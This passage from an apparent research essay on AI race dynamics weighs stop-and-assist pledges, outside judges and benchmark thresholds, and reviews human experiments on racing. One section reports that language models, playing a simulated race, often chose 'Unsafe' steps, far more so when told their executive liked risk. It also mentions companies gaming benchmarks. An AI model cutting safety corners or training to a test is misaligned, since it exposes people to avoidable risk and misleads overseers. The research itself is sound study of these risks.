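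Some changes in the measured gap between models come from changes to the index rather than the models. At the end of September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Four weeks later it was seven points behind, after Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests and their weights.

The rankings can't show what companies haven't released. Before the end of September, Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash class, and its best public model was 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Argon then closed the gap, scoring 23 points more than Google's last comparable model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google had presumably been making progress throughout those months, so anyone judging it by its public models would have badly underrated it. Argon and Carbon entered the index while only selected users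 could try them. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities of this kind also make it harder for companies to hold one another back.

Even a perfect ranking of companies' internal models would compare only their current abilities. A company with slightly weaker models might still reach AGI first if it had more computing power or a better research idea.

### Who could decide instead

From 2019, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that the clause appeared to end in April 2026. The panel would have had to judge only what OpenAI had already built, whereas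 a judge of the stop-and-assist pledge would have to forecast what two companies are about to build and assess one of them for safety.

An outside judge with access to both companies could deal with several of these problems. B could show the judge its best work without teaching A anything, and the companies would have less need to exchange plans directly. In the example, if B is six months ahead, replacing A's self-flattering assessment with that of an unbiased judge whose error is half as large raises the chance that A stops from 50% to 98%. This raises the most that B would give up to qualify from 14.5 to about 30, but it also raises B's early effort from 14.5 to nearly 20. A more reliable trigger therefore needs a strict safety condition. B has good reason to give the judge access, but A has less reason once it suspects it is behind, so A would have to accept the judge and grant access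 years in advance.

A **panel of forecasters** suits the two-year condition because that condition is about probability. Averaging their forecasts also reduces random error. If ten forecasters have independent errors of three months each, their average has an error of less than one month. But forecasters who read the same rankings and rumours will make many of the same mistakes. If half the variance of each forecaster's error comes from shared evidence, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error only to 2.2 months. Nobody can check the panel's record on AGI before it matters, although the pledger could choose people who have forecast earlier AI results well.

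A **measurable threshold**, such as a score on an agreed test, leaves the least room for excuses. But tests quickly become outdated. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test from its index because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, and gave more weight to tests with secret questions to stop companies from gaming the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 the day before, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), then 53 at the end of September and 57 in late October, as the index changed. Anyone who had written a score into a pledge in 2018 would have had to revise it many times, and each revision would be a chance to move the trigger. B would also be tempted to train its models for the test, because it gains so much when A stops.

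A threshold is therefore better used to start a review than to decide its outcome. A pledger could promise that once any company's model passes a certain test, an outside judge will examine both laboratories and a panel of forecasters will estimate each one's chance of success within two years. The judge would need written safety standards, published early enough for rivals to meet them. Making the test too easy would do little harm, because the review would only start too soon, but making it too hard might leave the judge too little time to finish before the race ends.

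## How people behave in experimental races when they lead, trail or can settle

An outside judge could determine who leads, but the effect of a pledge also depends on how competitors behave once they know. The models assume that competitors work out how much effort is best for them and choose that amount. Experiments in which people race for small sums of money test three parts of the argument: that laggards ease off, that rivals hurry when an early lead is worth more, and that people keep a promise to stop even when it costs them money.

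### Safe and unsafe steps

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to the AI debate, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and had them play in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a Safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an Unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

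Each round also paid a few points:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings by taking Unsafe steps. Their probability of losing everything they had earned in the race was the share of their steps that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

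A single Unsafe step could decide the race. Over nine rounds, each player gets 59 points if both always choose Safe. If one of them takes one Unsafe step, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, that player's risk is only 10%, so their expected payoff rises to 99 points. Players therefore had little reason to stay Safe unless they thought their rival would retaliate.

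From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare only the two higher risks, where they found no difference, and added the 10% group later. Players' scores on a test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival took an Unsafe step as after a Safe one. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe step would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one.

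The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third. A player who chose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. But if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the pattern reversed, and each step ahead raised the odds by about a fifth. Position had no clear effect when the researchers pooled these situations. They hadn't planned to separate them, and the result for two Safe moves only just reached statistical significance.

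The response to the rival's last move is more useful for assessing a pledge. It supports the idea that one competitor's restraint can calm another, since B would have no more Unsafe steps to respond to once A had stopped. But it also makes the rush before the trigger more worrying, because if B cuts corners to get ahead sooner, A will probably cut them too. The game leaves out the important possibility that a careless winner in a real AI race could ruin the loser as well.

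### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and compared their choices with the human data. The co-authors include both researchers from the first study. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, giving 60 sets of choices per model.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
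|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but people varied much more than most of the models. The researchers sorted the sets of choices into 11 common patterns of play. People produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sets fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People chose almost the same way whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%.

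Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, appetite for risk had almost no relationship with how they played.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as companies were added. But the number of companies also changed the payoffs in each round, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

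In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that trailing players gamble. When told to be risk-seeking, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). This may be because Unsafe steps had put it in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made hardly any difference to its choices.

A sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a language model has kept track of the race. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence about how companies would respond to a pledge. Simulated players might keep or break a promise mainly because of how the researchers worded their instructions.

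### Laggards who keep spending

Economists have tested more directly whether competitors ease off when they fall behind. In *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) had 108 students play 20 contests each, against a new opponent every time. The first player to win two rounds took a prize of 100, worth $4. In the basic version, which a third of the students played, each round was a Tullock contest.

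| | Predicted spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| First round, each player | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Second round, player who is ahead | 14.1 | 28.5 |
| Second round, player who is behind | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Third round, each player | 25 | About 32 |

Trailing players spent less than leaders, as the theory predicts, but they spent five times the predicted amount. They spent slightly more than they had in the first round. As a result, they won the second round 39% of the time instead of the predicted 25%.

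Players who had lost the first round spent another 36 on average and won back only about 20. A pledge to stop would have saved them money, although in theory it should have cost them 1.6. Their behavior weakens the assumption that A will stop whenever stopping leaves it better off. A pledger that hates to lose might need a larger penalty to make it stop than a calculating one would.

A's exit would also have been worth more to B than the theory predicts. A leader who faced no further opposition would have gained about 61, compared with a predicted 33. So if rivals are as stubborn as these students, a believable pledge could cause a bigger rush for the lead than the models predict.

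Trailing players give up when the gap is large enough. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 races among 94 people, using a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race in which luck plays no part. The first to collect 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could invest nothing, pay 0.2 for one point or pay 0.8 for two. If both invested, each got an extra point. As in the original model, a player who is two or more points behind should stop investing at once.

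| Points behind | Invested nothing | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Players who were at least five points behind invested nothing 94% of the time. Leaders were also too cautious. Players two points ahead should have slowed down, but they chose high effort 73% of the time. Players who started ahead won about 95% of their races, so this effort rarely changed the result. In the longer races, a two-point head start should have prevented any waste, but the pairs lost 20% of what they could have earned together.

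Kassab and Xie found that play was closer to the theory in the second half of each session, when people had more experience. The students in the best-of-three contests also spent less over time, though still too much. A race to AGI will presumably happen only once, so how people play before they gain experience may be the better guide.

Other experiments had similar results. In Zizzo's test of Harris and Vickers's race model, the race didn't come to resemble one with a single competitor as the gap widened. However, Mago and colleagues point out that Zizzo's players had limited budgets, so some may have been saving money for later rounds instead of reacting to their position. In a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, summarised by Kassab and Xie, stronger competition made level players invest more and laggards invest less.

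In the experiments, laggards who are slightly behind usually keep competing. A pledge to stop that is triggered at that point would therefore change their behavior, but it would also be hardest to keep.

### Rushing for an early prize

No experiment described here lets a player win a rival's exit, but Mago and colleagues tested something similar. In a second version of their contest, the winner of each round also received 25. In theory, this should raise each player's first-round spending by 4.8, from 16.4 to 21.2. Actual spending rose by 5, from 22.2 to 27.2.

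This is good evidence that people try harder early on when an early win is worth more, which supports the claim that a pledge brings effort forward. However, both players could win the extra 25, whereas a one-sided pledge rewards only B. B would also have to trust A to stop, while the money in the experiment was certain.

People also tried hardest when they were level and near the end. In the basic best-of-three contest, each player's spending rose from 22 in the first round to about 32 in the third. Zizzo's players invested more when level near the finish than when level earlier, but they invested more as they progressed whether or not they were level, so this may have had little to do with the competition. If a similar pattern holds among AI companies, a late trigger would remove A from the race when it would otherwise be fiercest.

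### Why people spend too much

Players overspent in all three versions of the best-of-three contest. The third version kept the prizes of 25 but gave luck a larger role, which should have made spending less worthwhile.

| Version | Predicted total per player | Actual total per player |
|---|---|---|
| One final prize | 32.0 | 60.8 |
| Final prize and round prizes | 50.5 | 76.3 |
| Round prizes and more luck | 21.3 | 58.2 |

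In the first version, players lost an average of 10.9 per contest, when they should have gained 18. When the rules changed, they responded in the right direction but not always by enough. For example, giving luck a larger role should have cut spending by 58%, but cut it by only 24%.

Mistakes probably explain some of this, since spending fell with practice. Some people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about half the participants spent money to win a contest whose prize was worth nothing. Others may care more about beating their opponent than about what they earn.

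Mago and colleagues suggest that past spending also affects how much people spend later. Players who had spent more in the first two rounds also spent more in the third, even though they couldn't get the earlier money back. Some people may spend a lot in every round regardless. But if past spending does make people more determined, a pledger that has invested heavily will find it harder to stop when the pledge requires it.

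It isn't clear how far these experimental results apply to companies. The students were playing for a few dollars, whereas a board of directors has advisers and far more money at stake. But the leaders of AI companies may care even more than students do about coming first.

### Cooperation that breaks down near the finish

The closest evidence on whether racers keep a settlement comes from a patent-race experiment by Silipo. In each stage, players could cooperate on research or invest separately. According to Kassab and Xie, players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line, which Silipo's model had predicted.

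This is discouraging for a pledge that takes effect only at the end, because people were willing to work together while the prize was far away but became less willing as it got closer. Players who began in unequal positions, as a pledger and a leader would, were also the least likely to cooperate. But it was in the interest of Silipo's players to break off, and they were free to, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep a public promise made in advance. It does support having A hand over staff, chips or research in stages, starting while the finish is still far off.

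### An experiment on the pledge itself

No published experiment appears to have tested a stop-and-assist pledge. Fernández Domingos and Han say that future versions of their game should include commitments and coordinated slowdowns, among other features.

The two-stage contest used earlier would suit this test because it gives clear predictions and players who keep the promise earn less. One player in each pair would be A and the other B. Researchers could randomly assign each pair to one of four versions.

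| Version | What happens if B wins the early stage | What selfish, calculating players would do |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | Both continue | B spends 8.3 in the early stage |
| Binding pledge | The computer removes A | B spends 19.8 in the early stage |
| Free promise | A decides whether to keep a promise to stop | A breaks it to gain 11.1, so B again spends 8.3 |
| Paid exit | B can offer A money to stop | They agree on a payment between 11.1 and 55.6 |

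Comparing the first two versions would show whether a reliable pledge makes B rush. If early spending varied as much between players as it did in the best-of-three contest, the experiment would need about 32 B players per group for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted difference.

The free promise would show whether people keep their word when doing so is against their interest. Some players would give up after losing the early stage even without a promise, so the researchers should compare how many stop in the first and third versions. They could then let A choose between a vague promise and a precise one, or let future opponents see whether A kept its word. In the paid version, half the pairs could have a binding agreement, while in the other half A could take the money and race on.

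A second experiment could test safety by adding Safe and Unsafe steps to the late stage, with a setback that wipes out both players' earnings. If A's exit makes B more careful, B should take fewer Unsafe steps once A has stopped. A could also have the option of paying to make B's Unsafe steps less dangerous. Researchers would see whether A still helps after losing the race, and whether B uses the help to finish more safely or just takes more Unsafe steps. Adding a third player who had made no promise would show whether B can slow down without losing to someone who is still racing.
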